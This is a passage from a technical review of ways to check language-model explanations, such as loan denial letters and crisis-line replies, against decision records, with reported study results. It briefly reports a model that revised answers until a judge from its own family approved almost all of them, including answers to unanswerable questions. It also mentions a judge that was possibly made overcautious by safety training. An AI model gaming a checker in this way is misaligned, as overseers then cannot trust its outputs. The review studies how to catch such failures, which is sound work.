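A language model that understands negation better than a string search can still make mistakes that the search cannot. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) reports a case involving mental-health chatbots. Two trainee clinical psychologists helped define four safety rules for the chatbots' replies. One rule requires any reply to a person in crisis to contain 988 (the US suicide and crisis line) or 911 (US emergency services).

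The researchers compared two ways of enforcing these rules on 294 conversations. In the first, an LLM judge (Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta) received the full rules and the conversation and decided which rules the reply had broken. In the second, the same model answered 15 factual questions about the conversation, a text search checked whether the reply contained 988 or 911, and a program applied the rules to the 16 answers.

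Sixty-five replies contained one of the numbers, but the judge objected to 55 of them for not providing a crisis resource. When asked as a factual question whether those 55 replies contained a recognised resource, the same model answered yes for 54. It could find the number but did not apply the rule correctly. When the judge wrote out its reasoning first, it still objected to 54 replies. It also gave identical verdicts in three repeated runs, so a majority vote across runs would not have corrected it.

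The text search could not have made any of these errors. Lyu and colleagues caution that the judge did not receive the search result, so the test doesn't show whether the judge would have applied the rule correctly with it. The test also covered only one model with one main prompt. But a judge that reads a required number and then reports it missing could make the same mistake with the review sentence in a loan letter.

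The rule-based method did worse than the judge, however, at deciding whether the person was in crisis. In 81 conversations where the clinicians' labels implied no violation, it wrongly required a crisis number 39 times, compared with 23 for the judge. Each method missed 2 of the 13 real violations. The extra false alarms came from the model's answers about the user's message and from a policy of assuming the worst whenever an answer was uncertain, not from the text search.

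Separating the search from the questions also made it easier to find the cause of a problem. After the team revised the rules and reworded the questions, the system blocked 16.0% of replies to 500 borderline prompts, up from 6.0%. When the researchers applied the new rules to the old answers, only one outcome changed, so the increase came mainly from rewording the questions.

Because the search looks for an exact match, it fails a reply that names a hotline or tells the user to call a crisis line without giving either number. Two of the five chatbots in the study never gave a number in this form. The search would also pass a reply that told the user not to call 988. The clinicians kept another deliberately blunt rule, which forbids numerical targets in conversations about eating disorders. It counts "1,200 calories is too low" as a target, even though the sentence argues against eating so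 little.

### Where text rules are the better tool

Text rules work best where the exact wording matters. The clearest case in the loan letter is the sentence about the right to a review, which must appear verbatim. A validator can standardize spacing, line breaks and quotation marks, then compare the sentence character by character. It should also check the text that follows, since adding "This does not apply to your case" would tell the applicant they have no such right while leaving the required sentence intact. One way to prevent this is to require the sentence to be its own paragraph at the end of the letter.

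Keyword checks also work for amounts if the letter states them in a fixed form. The validator above would pass "seven months" because it reads only digits, and would reject "46.5%" even if the lender had rounded that figure to 46% for the record. It accepts the swapped percentages because it checks each number without its label. If every letter must contain the line "Debt-to-income ratio: 46% (limit: 40%)", the same search checks each number together with its label. The rest of the letter can then explain the figures, but any other number in it still needs checking.

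Dates need one agreed format, because 3/4/2026 means 3 April in Britain and March 4 in the United States. With a format such as "3 April 2026", a program can compare the date with the record and check whether a deadline is correct. A language model could also do this, but it has no advantage over ordinary date arithmetic.

Lists of prohibited terms are useful when a miss would be much worse than a false alarm. For example, a US lender may want a person to read any letter that mentions race or sex, because discrimination on those grounds is banned. But a search for the letters "age" also matches "mortgage" and "average". Searching for the whole word avoids this but still flags "age of automobile", which is an accepted reason under US credit rules. The validator also has to skip the required passage on discrimination, which names the protected characteristics.

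If a lender's notice gives reasons only in standard phrases such as "length of employment", a rule-based program can compare the whole list with the record and find every addition, omission and change of order. Once a language model turns the list into sentences, a text search can still confirm the fixed parts of the notice, but checking the explanation requires a method that accounts for its meaning.

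## What do extraction, entailment models and judges catch that text rules miss?

The letter with the swapped percentages passed every text rule because it contained the right words and numbers. To reject it, a validator has to detect that the letter gives the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as 40% and the lender's limit as 46%. Current methods use a model to read the letter. The model can list the letter's claims for a program to check, test whether the letter and the record follow from each other, grade the letter as a judge, or translate it into logic. Each method can catch errors that no word list covers, but can fail if the model misreads the letter.

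### Listing the claims without seeing the record

A lender can use an extractor, like those in the Antwerp studies, to check each letter before sending it. The extractor receives the letter and a form to fill in, but not the decision record. Suppose the fictitious applicant's letter reads:

> We have denied your loan application. Your debt-to-income ratio is 40% and our limit is 46%. You have also approached several other banks recently. You have the right to a review within 30 days.

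An ordinary program then compares the completed form with the record:

| Field | Extracted from the letter | Decision record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Denied | Denied | Match |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 40%, limit 46% | 46%, limit 40% | Two wrong numbers |
| Time in current job | Not mentioned | 8 months, minimum 12 | Omission |
| Approaches to other banks | Counted against her | Nothing | Invented reason |
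| Review | Right to one within 30 days | Right to one within 30 days | Match |

The text rules would have flagged only the missing job, so the letter would have passed if the language model had added the job and changed nothing else.

An extractor given the record might enter the record's ratio of 46% in the form despite the swap. A prompt can tell it not to, but withholding the record is safer because the extractor then can't copy from it.

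*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of hiding the reference in a related task, which is to check whether a formal specification means the same as the English requirement behind it. One model describes the specification in plain English without seeing the requirement, and a second compares the description with the requirement. In one case, the requirement was to remove the first element of a list, but the specification removed the last. The first model wrote that the result contained everything except the last element, and the second model found the mismatch.

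The researchers tested 3,234 pairs in four formal languages. The tool scored 88–93% on the average of two rates: the share of correct pairs it accepted and the share of faulty pairs it rejected. Letting the first model see the requirement lowered the scores by 0.8–3.0 percentage points. A single model that read both texts and had the same list of harmless differences in its prompt scored 83–89%.

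These results modestly support hiding the record. The two-step method did better mainly because it accepted more correct pairs. In one language it caught fewer faulty pairs, 88.4% instead of 95.9%. When the second model was also given the specification, the advantage nearly vanished with the strongest model.

If the extractor misses a sentence about the applicant's job, the program wrongly reports an omission. Missing an addition, such as the sentence about other banks, is more dangerous because the program has nothing to compare, so the letter passes and nobody finds the error without rereading letters that passed.

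A badly designed extraction form also keeps errors out of the comparison. The Antwerp extractors' form had no field for an invented reason from outside the trained model's inputs. A form for live use needs a field for any other reason and another for promises and advice. Otherwise, a promise that the applicant will qualify with a ratio of 40% is left out of the comparison.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline that translates a written policy into code and checks that every requirement has a corresponding rule, and vice versa. A lender could adapt this check by having the extractor quote the sentence behind each claim, then flagging any letter with an unquoted sentence. This would reveal sentences the extractor skipped, but not those whose meaning it only partly captured.

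Misreadings also cause false alarms. At the error rate Van den Bulck and colleagues found for their extractor, a check could wrongly reject up to 60 of 1,000 correct letters.

### Testing both directions

An entailment model estimates how likely it is that one text (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). In *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, Dušek and Kasner introduced a way to check generated text by running such a model in both directions between the record and the text. The check finds an omission when a recorded fact doesn't follow from the text, and an addition or change when the text doesn't follow from the record.

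The record first has to be in sentences, which a program can produce by filling in templates. Consider this letter:

> We have denied your loan because your debt-to-income ratio of 46% is above our limit of 40%. You have also approached several other banks recently.

A perfect entailment model would give these results:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | The lender denied the loan. | Follows | Present |
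| Letter | The debt-to-income ratio, 46% against a limit of 40%, was a reason. | Follows | Present |
| Letter | The time in the current job, 8 months against a minimum of 12, was a reason. | Neutral | Omission |
| Letter | The applicant has the right to a review within 30 days. | Neutral | Omission |
| Record | First sentence of the letter | Follows | Supported |
| Record | Second sentence of the letter | Neutral | Addition |

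Dušek and Kasner test the whole text at once for additions. Checking each sentence separately, as here, also shows which one contains the addition, but a sentence such as "This counted against you" means little without the one before it. The omission test should include only facts that the letter has to contain. Otherwise, every background value that the letter leaves out will count as missing.

The researchers compared their method with the tuned slot-error script on restaurant descriptions that experts had labelled. The table shows how often each method correctly sorted the descriptions into accurate and faulty ones:

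| Method | Written by machines | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned text patterns | 99.5% | 88.5% |
| Entailment model, specific templates | 97.8% | 70.0% |
| Entailment model, one generic template | 83.3% | 64.0% |

The entailment model did worse than the script, but it needed only eight hand-written templates and no training on restaurant descriptions. Replacing the specific templates with a generic one for every fact, "The [property] of [restaurant] is [value]", cut the share of flagged machine-written descriptions that were actually faulty from 84% to 36%. A lender's records contain few types of facts, so writing a good template for each is practical.

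Newer fact-checking models decide whether a document supports a claim. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, tested several on 522 answers to questions about written policies. In 349 cases the answer was valid. The researchers made most of the faulty answers by removing a necessary condition, negating the claim, or combining contradictory conditions:

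| Method | Faulty answers approved | Valid answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 47.2% | 87.6% |
| MiniCheck | 28.9% | 69.3% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 15.0% | 71.3% |
| One LLM judge (Claude Sonnet 3.7) | 15.6% | 53.5% |
| Three LLM judge verdicts, all favourable | 5.0% | 29.0% |

RefChecker and MiniCheck compare claims with a reference text, while SelfCheckGPT looks for inconsistencies between several responses. A lender could not rely on a checker that approved 29% of faulty letters. However, the test questions often required combining several conditions from a policy, which is harder than comparing a letter with a short record. All of these tools also date from 2025 or earlier.

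Some of the checkers' weaknesses are predictable, although the overall rates don't show which errors they missed. Dušek and Kasner's model rejected "cheap" for a price range of less than £20, and "adult-only" for a restaurant whose record said it was not family-friendly. The first requires interpreting a number and the second a negation. The same model might well reject "your debts take nearly half your income" as a description of 46%. For exact figures, it is safer to extract the numbers and compare them with a program.

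Implied causes are probably harder still to catch. "We looked carefully at your credit history and are unable to offer you a loan" doesn't state that the credit history was the reason, but most applicants would conclude that it was. If the record mentions both the credit history and the refusal, an entailment model could reasonably accept the sentence. An extractor could also miss the implied cause unless it is instructed to record implied claims as well as stated ones.

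### Asking a judge to grade the letter

An LLM judge reads the letter and the record together and gives a verdict. Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024), in *Explingo*, built such a judge for explanations of trained models. GPT-4o first turns SHAP values into prose, then uses a separate prompt to grade the prose for accuracy and completeness. An organisation can use the grade as a live check and show the usual chart of SHAP values when the text scores too low.

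The wording of the judge's question made a large difference. When the question was how accurate the information was, given the SHAP values, the judge marked down accurate texts for leaving out some of the values. It also regularly missed errors in the direction of an input's effect when the values were right. Zytek and colleagues added explicit instructions for both cases, replaced a yes-or-no question with a two-point scale, and had the model reason before grading. For completeness, they had it check the inputs one by one, because it had often overlooked inputs missing from the text.

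The final accuracy prompt agreed with human labels on 48 of 50 texts. It caught 15 of the 16 faulty texts and approved 33 of the 34 accurate ones. However, only eight of the faulty texts had a wrong direction. The researchers also tuned the prompt on the same 50 texts, so its accuracy on new texts may be lower.

The judge failed on some other data. It gave every explanation in one set, about malware in PDF files, zero for accuracy. Zytek and colleagues suspect that phrases such as "the larger file size" caused this, because the judge had no information on typical file sizes. A judge might similarly reject "your debt-to-income ratio is high" if the record didn't include the 40% limit.

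The judge also rejected a text that correctly reported that, according to the SHAP values, a mushroom's lack of odour and broad gills made it more likely to be poisonous. Zytek and colleagues speculate that safety training had made the judge cautious. Another possibility is that the judge relied on what it had learned about mushrooms, since the same two features made a mushroom less likely to be poisonous in another example from the same data. If so, a judge could approve a plausible falsehood about the "critical" credit history in the German loan data and reject the faithful version. It would then be least reliable for the odd reasons that letter-writing models most often get wrong.

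Running the judge several times does not solve this problem. *Explingo* graded each text five times and would have raised an alert if fewer than four grades agreed, but at least four always did. A model can make the same mistake every time, as did the judge that kept overlooking crisis numbers. On the policy questions, where verdicts varied more, requiring three favourable verdicts instead of one made the judge stricter but reduced its accuracy from 63.7% to 50.9%, because it rejected so many valid answers.

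Judges can be too lenient or too strict, depending on the task. In the recourse study, they approved most explanations when asked only about correctness, and in *RGDT-Bench* they could barely tell complete grounds from incomplete ones. Yet Claude Sonnet 3.7 rejected almost half of the valid policy answers. In the *claimcheck* experiments, a single model that saw both texts rejected 20% of correct program specifications and missed a quarter of the cases where the requirement contained the error. An organisation therefore has to measure both wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections on its own letters.

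A judge's leniency is more dangerous when a model can rewrite a text until the judge approves it. Bayless and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 3.7 revise rejected answers up to ten times, using the feedback from each checking method. When the same model was also the judge, it approved 42.0% of the original answers, 94.6% after one revision and 99.8% after ten. Fourteen of the questions had no answer in the source text, but the judge eventually approved an answer to each. When three judge verdicts had to agree, nine of these answers passed.

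Some of this may be a preference for text from the judge's own model family, but the experiment doesn't separate that from ordinary leniency. *Explingo* can't show it either, because it used GPT-4o as both writer and judge, and its 50 test texts deliberately covered different levels of accuracy. Measuring such a preference would require judges from several model families to score texts by several models that contain the same errors. Until then, using another developer's model as the judge is a simple precaution.

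Human ratings are not always a good standard for testing a judge. Feustel, Rach and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, had experts and laypeople rate explanations of loan and diabetes predictions. Experts rated the language model's texts as less factually correct than fixed templates, while laypeople rated them as more correct. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.02 for the experts' ratings of factual correctness and 0.04 for those of the three laypeople who agreed most. Alpha can be low when nearly all texts are correct, so the raters may have disagreed less than these figures suggest. Planted errors are still a better test than opinions, because researchers know what is wrong with each text.

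### Testing the claims as logic

A solver is a program that determines exactly whether a conclusion follows from a set of rules. The text rules passed the promise that the applicant will qualify if she lowers her ratio to 40%, but a solver could reject it. A language model would first translate the promise into a premise (a ratio of 40% and 8 months in the job) and a conclusion (loan approved). The solver would then determine that the conclusion is false under the lender's rules.

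Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells Automated Reasoning checks, in which language models translate a company's written policy and each chatbot answer about it into logic, and a solver checks the answer against the policy. Bayless and colleagues, nearly all of whom worked for AWS, give the example of a park that charges $50 for admission. In the low season, a senior with $35.40 asks whether she can get in, and the chatbot says she doesn't have enough. The ordinary senior discount brings the price to $35.75 with tax, but she could get in for about $35.34 by buying park credit for less than its face value. The solver found this option, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the chatbot's answer.

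The strictest version used three language models to translate each answer and required all the translations to agree. On the 522 policy answers, it approved 2.5% of the faulty ones, fewer than any other method, but only 15.6% of the valid ones. A version with a single translation approved 4.2% of the faulty answers and 31.7% of the valid ones.

The researchers emphasise a different figure, a "soundness" of 99.2%. This is the share of all answers that the check did not wrongly approve, so it depends on how many faulty answers the test contains. If 10 of 1,000 answers were faulty, a check that approved everything would have a soundness of 99%, and one that rejected everything would have 100%.

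AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". In the paper, the version with 99.2% soundness had an accuracy, in the usual sense, of 42.7% because it rejected so many valid answers. The announcement came out three months before the paper and may be based on a different test. Nobody outside the company appears to have published an evaluation of the product.

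Errors can enter when the system translates the policy into rules. Under one airline's policy, passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated were not entitled to a refund, with exceptions listed later. The translated rules left out the exceptions, so the check rejected a correct answer that someone denied boarding could get a refund.

After people spent several hours correcting that policy's translation, the share of valid answers approved rose from 25.0% to 45.5%, and the number of faulty answers approved fell from 2 of 18 to none. With only 18 faulty answers in the test, the true approval rate for faulty answers could still be as high as about 15%. A lender whose decision rules already exist as code can use that code instead of translating its policy, but it still has to translate the letter.

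Bayless and colleagues mention unclear pronouns, unstated time limits and nested negations as causes of mistranslation. Mistranslating a small word can also make the solver reject a correct sentence, for example if a letter says the applicant "may qualify" and the model translates this as "will qualify". AWS tells customers in its documentation to test the translation with sample questions and answers.

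A solver can't detect a mistranslation, because it correctly solves whatever problem it is given. *HyperLogic* (2026), a set of reasoning problems in Chinese, gives the same warning about its own solver-based answers. In an example from Amster and colleagues, a program should sort a list, but the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, so a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. In their tests, all 182 faulty specifications or requirements in one formal language came with programs that passed formal verification.

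Two studies suggest how often such systems go wrong. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' mathematical proofs into the formal language Lean. The system marked 11 of 56 fully correct proofs as containing an error and another 4 as incomplete. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025), models explained rules about who may access what, then rebuilt the rules from their own explanations. The best reasoning model's rebuilt rules were equivalent to the originals 93.7% of the time, compared with 15.4–45.8% for models without reasoning. When the rules differed, the model could have changed the meaning while writing the explanation or while translating it back.

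Translating the logic back into English can reveal some of these errors, but a model may misread the text the same way in both directions. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* acknowledges that its tests measure consistency with the model's interpretation of the policy, not with an independent human interpretation. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) warns that even translations that pass such a check need expert review before any safety-critical use.

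Asking questions with fixed-format answers avoids the need to translate free text. Gross and Spieker (2026) did this in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, with models meant to explain the decisions of other software. They used seven small problems, such as crossing a slippery grid or scheduling jobs before a deadline. For each problem, a program called a model checker calculated the exact chance of reaching the goal from every possible situation. Gross and Spieker then asked three language models questions such as which action was best or worst, or whether the goal was still reachable.

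Qwen3.5 passed 85% of the tests and Gemma 4 31B passed 70%. Gemma 3 1B passed 43%, below the 51% for random guessing, though it matched guessing when the researchers stopped selecting harder cases. Qwen3.5's results ranged from 99% on a river-crossing puzzle to 59% on job scheduling, where guessing scored 53%. This variation is a reason to doubt the researchers' suggestion that the results indicate how far to trust the same models on problems without exact answers.

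The questions test knowledge that an explanation would need, so a model that fails them can't be relied on to explain decisions correctly. Because a model that passes may still write a faulty explanation, a lender that used similar questions to choose a model would still have to check its letters. It could ask, for example, whether the fictitious applicant would get the loan with a ratio of 38% and 8 months in her job.

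The result of a formal check also depends on what the solver has to prove. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) tests explanations of a security policy's decisions by checking whether the facts they cite guarantee the decision. A letter that cites only the applicant's debt-to-income ratio would pass this test, because that ratio alone guarantees a refusal. The solver would have to test recourse validity instead to detect that the letter omits her time in the job.

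### Which method catches which error

In the table, "measured" means a study tested the method on labelled texts or checked its results by hand. Most of these texts were restaurant descriptions or explanations of trained models, not real decision letters. "Inferred" means the entry follows from how the method works or from the fictitious examples. The entries don't rank the methods, because the studies used different texts and counted errors differently.

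| Error | Text rules | Extract and compare | Two-way entailment | LLM judge | Formal check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented reason | Only if listed (measured) | If the form has a field for it (inferred) | Usually (measured) | Often (inferred) | If it rejects text it can't translate (inferred) |
| Omission | With predictable wording (measured) | Usually (measured) | Usually (measured) | If it goes through the facts one by one (measured) | Only if it tests for other reasons (inferred) |
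| Contradiction of the outcome | Only listed wordings (inferred) | Usually (inferred) | Usually (inferred) | Usually (inferred) | If the translation is right (inferred) |
| Sign error | Rarely (inferred) | Usually (measured) | If the record states the direction (inferred) | With explicit instructions (measured) | If the translation is right (inferred) |
| Wrong number | Misses swapped numbers (inferred) | Usually (measured) | Unreliable (inferred) | Usually (measured) | If the translation is right (inferred) |
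| Wrong order of importance | Only in fixed lists (inferred) | Usually (measured) | If the record states the order (inferred) | Uncertain (inferred) | Only if the rules include the order (inferred) |
| Advice that would not work | No (inferred) | With a field for advice and a rerun of the decision (inferred) | Often (inferred) | Strong judges that have the rules (measured) | If the translation is right (inferred) |

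## How can explanations be built so that fewer errors reach the reader?

Every check on a finished letter misses some errors, so a lender may prefer to keep the language model from making them. The less of the letter the model writes, the fewer errors it can introduce. The table compares five designs, ordered from least to most freedom for the model. In the table, "impossible" means that a correctly working program prevents the error. The term applies only to differences between the letter and the decision record, because no letter-writing design can correct a wrong record.

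| Design | What the language model does | Errors that become impossible | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | Nothing | All of them, if the template is right | Mistakes in the template |
| Approved sentences | Puts finished sentences in order | Invented reasons, omissions, wrong numbers, sign errors | A misleading order |
| Locked fields | Writes the text around reasons and numbers that a program inserts | Wrong or missing content in the fields | Any error in the surrounding text |
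| Free text with checks | Writes the whole letter | Only those that an exact check covers, such as a missing required sentence | Everything else the checks miss |
| Free text with a critic | Writes the letter and revises it on request | The same as with checks alone | Errors the critic misses and new ones from the revision |

### Templates and approved sentences

Programmers used templates long before large language models. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023) cites examples from 1983 onwards. For the fictitious loan applicant, a template could read "Your [factor] is [value]; our limit is [limit]." This works for her debt-to-income ratio, but for her time in the job it would produce "our limit is 12 months", although 12 months is a minimum. The lender therefore needs a separate sentence for each reason, which is manageable because its software already has a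 fixed list of reason codes.

A faulty template puts the same mistake in every letter that uses it, so a tester can find it by reading one letter of each kind. A language model might make the mistake in only one letter in fifty, so the same check would probably miss it. Templates are weakest in cases that nobody planned for, such as the students whose main factors were all good but whose predicted risk was still over the limit. Once a developer notices such a case, they can write a sentence for it and program the system to use that sentence whenever the case occurs.

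When a letter uses only approved sentences, a program first produces all the sentences it needs and numbers them. The language model returns only an order, such as 1, 3, 2, 4, and the program checks that each number appears exactly once. A sentence's meaning can still depend on its position. For example, if the model puts "This was the main reason" after a sentence about a lesser reason, such as the applicant's job, the letter gives the wrong main reason. Each sentence therefore has to make sense by itself, and if it does, a fixed order would probably work about as well as one chosen by the model.

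The program must also offer the model only sentences from this applicant's record. A model that could choose from all the lender's sentences might return a valid number for a reason that doesn't apply to her. *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search* (2026) describes the same kind of failure in systems that write rules from operational records, where the output followed the required format but had no connection to the available records. However, text that stays close to the records can be less specific and less natural. In the paper, a version that used no candidates from a language model scored highest on one of the main measures, but much lower on average and overall.

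### Locked fields

A model can also write the letter with placeholders, which a program then replaces with entries from the record:

> We're sorry that we can't offer you this loan. Your debt-to-income ratio is {ratio}, and our limit is {ratio_limit}.

If the model writes placeholders and a program fills in the numbers, the model can't write 45% instead of 40%, but it can swap the placeholders for the applicant's ratio and the lender's limit. The lender can prevent this by using one placeholder for the whole fixed statement, so that {reason_1} becomes "your debt-to-income ratio is 46%, and our limit is 40%". The program then rejects any draft that has digits outside the placeholders, or that omits or repeats a required placeholder.

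The text around the fields can still be wrong. A model could write "{reason_1}, but this did not affect our decision", or add that the applicant has approached several other banks. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* acknowledges this weakness in its own version of the method. A validator can forbid the names of known factors outside the fields. This is much simpler than checking what the letter claims about each factor, but it would miss reasons that aren't on the list of known factors.

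The surrounding text may also suggest why a factor matters, and a program can't check those suggestions against the record. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues explored whether perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, could identify implausible suggestions. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* tried the same measure but dropped it after finding negligible differences between original and revised texts. A lender that doesn't want unsupported suggestions in its letters should forbid them in the prompt and look for them in its audits.

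### A critic that requests corrections

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, published in March 2026, tests in detail the approach of letting a model write freely and then correct itself. The researchers started with 100 explanations of predictions about students, football matches, loans, diabetes and strokes. DeepSeek-V3 had written four versions of this set, and the researchers used the worst one to leave room for improvement. Each explanation was supposed to cover the four most important inputs in at most ten sentences.

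In each round, the same kind of extractor as in the other Antwerp studies checked the text against the SHAP table, and the writing model revised the text using the resulting list of errors. In the simplest version, the list only identified the errors, such as a wrong value for savings. In another, a rule-based critic also supplied the correct entry. A third version added a language model that suggested ways to improve the text's flow.

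With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the simplest feedback, the number of faulty texts fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and 3 after two. Other models needed more help. The table shows how many of the 100 texts the extractor still rejected after two revisions:

| Model | Told what was wrong | Also given the correct entry | Also given advice on flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 8 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 10 | 24 |
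| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 | 7 | 24 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 5 | 41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 12 | 35 |

Supplying the correct entry helped the three models that had done worst without it. Claude's count was higher with that feedback, partly because many of the texts that the extractor still rejected were arguably correct when the researchers read them. The researchers concluded that the versions without advice on flow were about equally good for Claude.

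Advice on flow introduced serious errors. The model giving it suggested grouping all the favourable factors together, which broke the order of importance, and sometimes recommended reversing a factor's direction so that the text would make more sense. For Mistral, this left more faulty texts than at the start. A lender that wants smoother letters should therefore polish them before the last check.

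Some errors survived because the feedback was unhelpful. One text correctly mentioned a student's failed classes last but introduced them with "most critically", which the extractor reasonably interpreted as a higher ranking. The critic's feedback to the writing model was to change only the order of the sentences. The order was already right, so the model left the text as it was.

When the researchers allowed nine revisions, most models stopped improving after the second, although Llama needed six. At the end, the extractor still rejected 27 texts across the five models, but it had misread 23 of them, which were arguably correct. Further revisions would mostly have changed texts that didn't need it. After two revisions, 80–97% of ranks were correct in texts with eight inputs, compared with 93–98% in texts with four.

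To reduce misreadings, the researchers had all five models extract the claims and took a majority vote. This left Claude with one faulty text out of 100. Its value for savings was still wrong because the feedback had never included the correct one. Voting made DeepSeek's results worse in several versions, because DeepSeek was the best at reading difficult texts and weaker models could outvote it.

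The true share of faulty texts is probably higher than one in 100. The same extraction method guided the revisions and scored the result, so a text with an error that the extractor missed would end the revisions and count as correct. The researchers considered such cases rare and did not look for them. Their formula also counts a missing value as correct, so a model told that "five times a week" is wrong could replace it with "often" and pass.

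### Requiring evidence for each verdict

A validator can reduce the effect of misreadings by accepting a model's verdict only when it comes with a quotation. In *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification*, Hölter, Geis and colleagues tested this in September 2026 on a different task, checking whether a patient's notes support the services a doctor billed. In this task, the language model contributes to the decision itself.

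Ordinary code handles everything that depends only on structured data. It finds the fee catalogue valid on the date of treatment, looks up each billing code, adds up the quantities and checks for services that can't be billed together. The model then assesses whether the notes support each service, contradict it or lack information that the catalogue requires. If it answers that the notes support or contradict a service, it must quote them, and the program checks that the quotation appears there word for word. Without a valid quotation, the program discards the answer and records that the basis for a decision is incomplete.

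Another fixed rule derives the result for the whole case from these entries. Any contradiction or broken rule leads to rejection. Otherwise, if an entry is incomplete or a rule is missing, the system declines to decide. This is called failing closed, because a fault in the process can block an approval but can't produce one.

The researchers tested four models on 36 invented cases and compared the system with a single prompt that had the same model do everything:

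| Model | Correct results, full system | Correct results, single prompt | Wrongly approved, full system | Wrongly approved, single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma4:31b | 28 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| medgemma:27b | 22 | 19 | 5 | 14 |
| qwen3:14b | 33 | 32 | 0 | 2 |
| qwen3:4b | 28 | 32 | 1 | 0 |

Across all four models, the system gave slightly fewer correct results, 111 instead of 118 out of 144, but wrongly approved 6 cases instead of 16. Nearly all of the reduction in wrong approvals came from medgemma:27b. These results are weak evidence about real billing, because each model was run only once and two of the researchers had curated the cases from drafts by a language model.

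Deriving the result by rule prevented one kind of inconsistency. In one case, the single-prompt version using qwen3:14b reported that no rule existed for a billed code but still approved the whole case. The full system recorded the missing rule and returned no decision.

Across the system and a variant with less detailed rules, the quotation requirement overturned 21 verdicts, 19 of them correct. In one case, the notes expressly stated that an examination had not taken place. The model gemma4:31b correctly found a contradiction but supplied no quotation, so the system declined to decide a case it should have rejected. The requirement is also easy to satisfy, since a single quoted letter would pass and the system does not check whether the quoted words are relevant.

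Giving the models a list of required details had a clearer benefit. Fourteen services lacked information that the catalogue required. Every model recognised more of these services with the list, and the totals ranged from 5 to 14 with it and from 0 to 11 without it. If an extractor for loan letters quotes the sentence behind each claim, the program can discard any claim whose quoted words aren't in the letter. The extractor can still misunderstand a sentence that it quotes correctly.

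### Falling back to a template

If a loan letter fails its checks, the lender still has to send something, so the software can discard the draft and fill in a template from the decision record. *Less Is More* (2026) describes a word game whose hints come from a small language model on the player's phone. The paper calls a guaranteed fallback the core design principle for such software, and the game works even if the model never produces a usable hint.

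Fallback also makes false alarms matter less, because the applicant still receives a correct letter, though a plainer one. The lender can therefore use stricter checks than it could if every rejected letter went to staff. A template can't help when the decision record is incomplete, so those cases still have to go to a person.

*DACRI* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) used this design for recommendations for responding to supply-chain disruptions. A ranking program chose the action, and a language model only described it. A validator then checked the names and numbers in the description. In 540 attempts, a template replaced 9.6% of the texts, and every final text kept the chosen action. That result comes from the validator and the template together, so it doesn't show that the language model always stated the chosen action correctly. Huang and colleagues also say they did not measure general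 faithfulness, so a text could name the right action and still give a wrong reason for it.

Code should decide when to use the template. *Lost in the Fallback* (2026) tested models that choose from a fixed list of actions, including a fallback that passes the case to another process. A model could recognise an input correctly and still fail to choose the fallback when the rules required it. A lender that tells its model "use the standard letter if you are unsure" is also relying on the model to choose a fallback when instructed.

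Each extra attempt before the fallback also gives an error another chance to pass the check. Suppose an applicant's record is so odd that the model gets a sign wrong in every draft, and the check misses this error in 40% of drafts. A faulty letter then gets through 40% of the time with one attempt and 78% of the time with three, because only one draft has to pass. This may partly explain why the judge in the experiment by Bayless and colleagues approved almost every answer after ten revisions. A reasonable limit for a letter is one revision with specific feedback, followed by the template if that fails, since most of the improvement in the March 2026 study came from the first revision.

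### Is free text worth the risk?

The main argument for free text is that people understand it. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to turn SHAP values into short stories and ran several surveys. In one, participants played a bank employee reviewing a credit model's assessments and answered questions about why an applicant had received a good or poor assessment and how changing the inputs would affect it. They gave significantly more correct answers with a story than with a SHAP chart. Among data scientists, 83% said they were likely to use such stories to communicate with a general audience.

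A smaller pilot in *LLMs for XAI* (2024) also found that more participants preferred narratives overall (12 of 20) than bar charts (4). The researchers used only the best-rated narratives in the comparison, so ordinary ones might have done less well.

Both studies compared prose with charts. Neither tested whether a language model's text is easier to understand than a well-written fixed template, which also produces prose. Martens and colleagues found that the stories convinced most lay readers, but these readers saw only the story and a list of the inputs, not the SHAP values, so they could not tell whether the story was true.

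Good prose may also fail to help people make decisions. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested explanations of weekly forecasts of a household's electricity use. The explanations came from a method that had scored highly for plausibility and clarity. Instead of people, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 played the readers and made 2,730 judgments, with and without an explanation:

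| Task | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off the forecast is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task in a second experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how changed inputs will affect the forecast | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five worked examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a forecast based on corrupted data | 30.0% | 15.0% |

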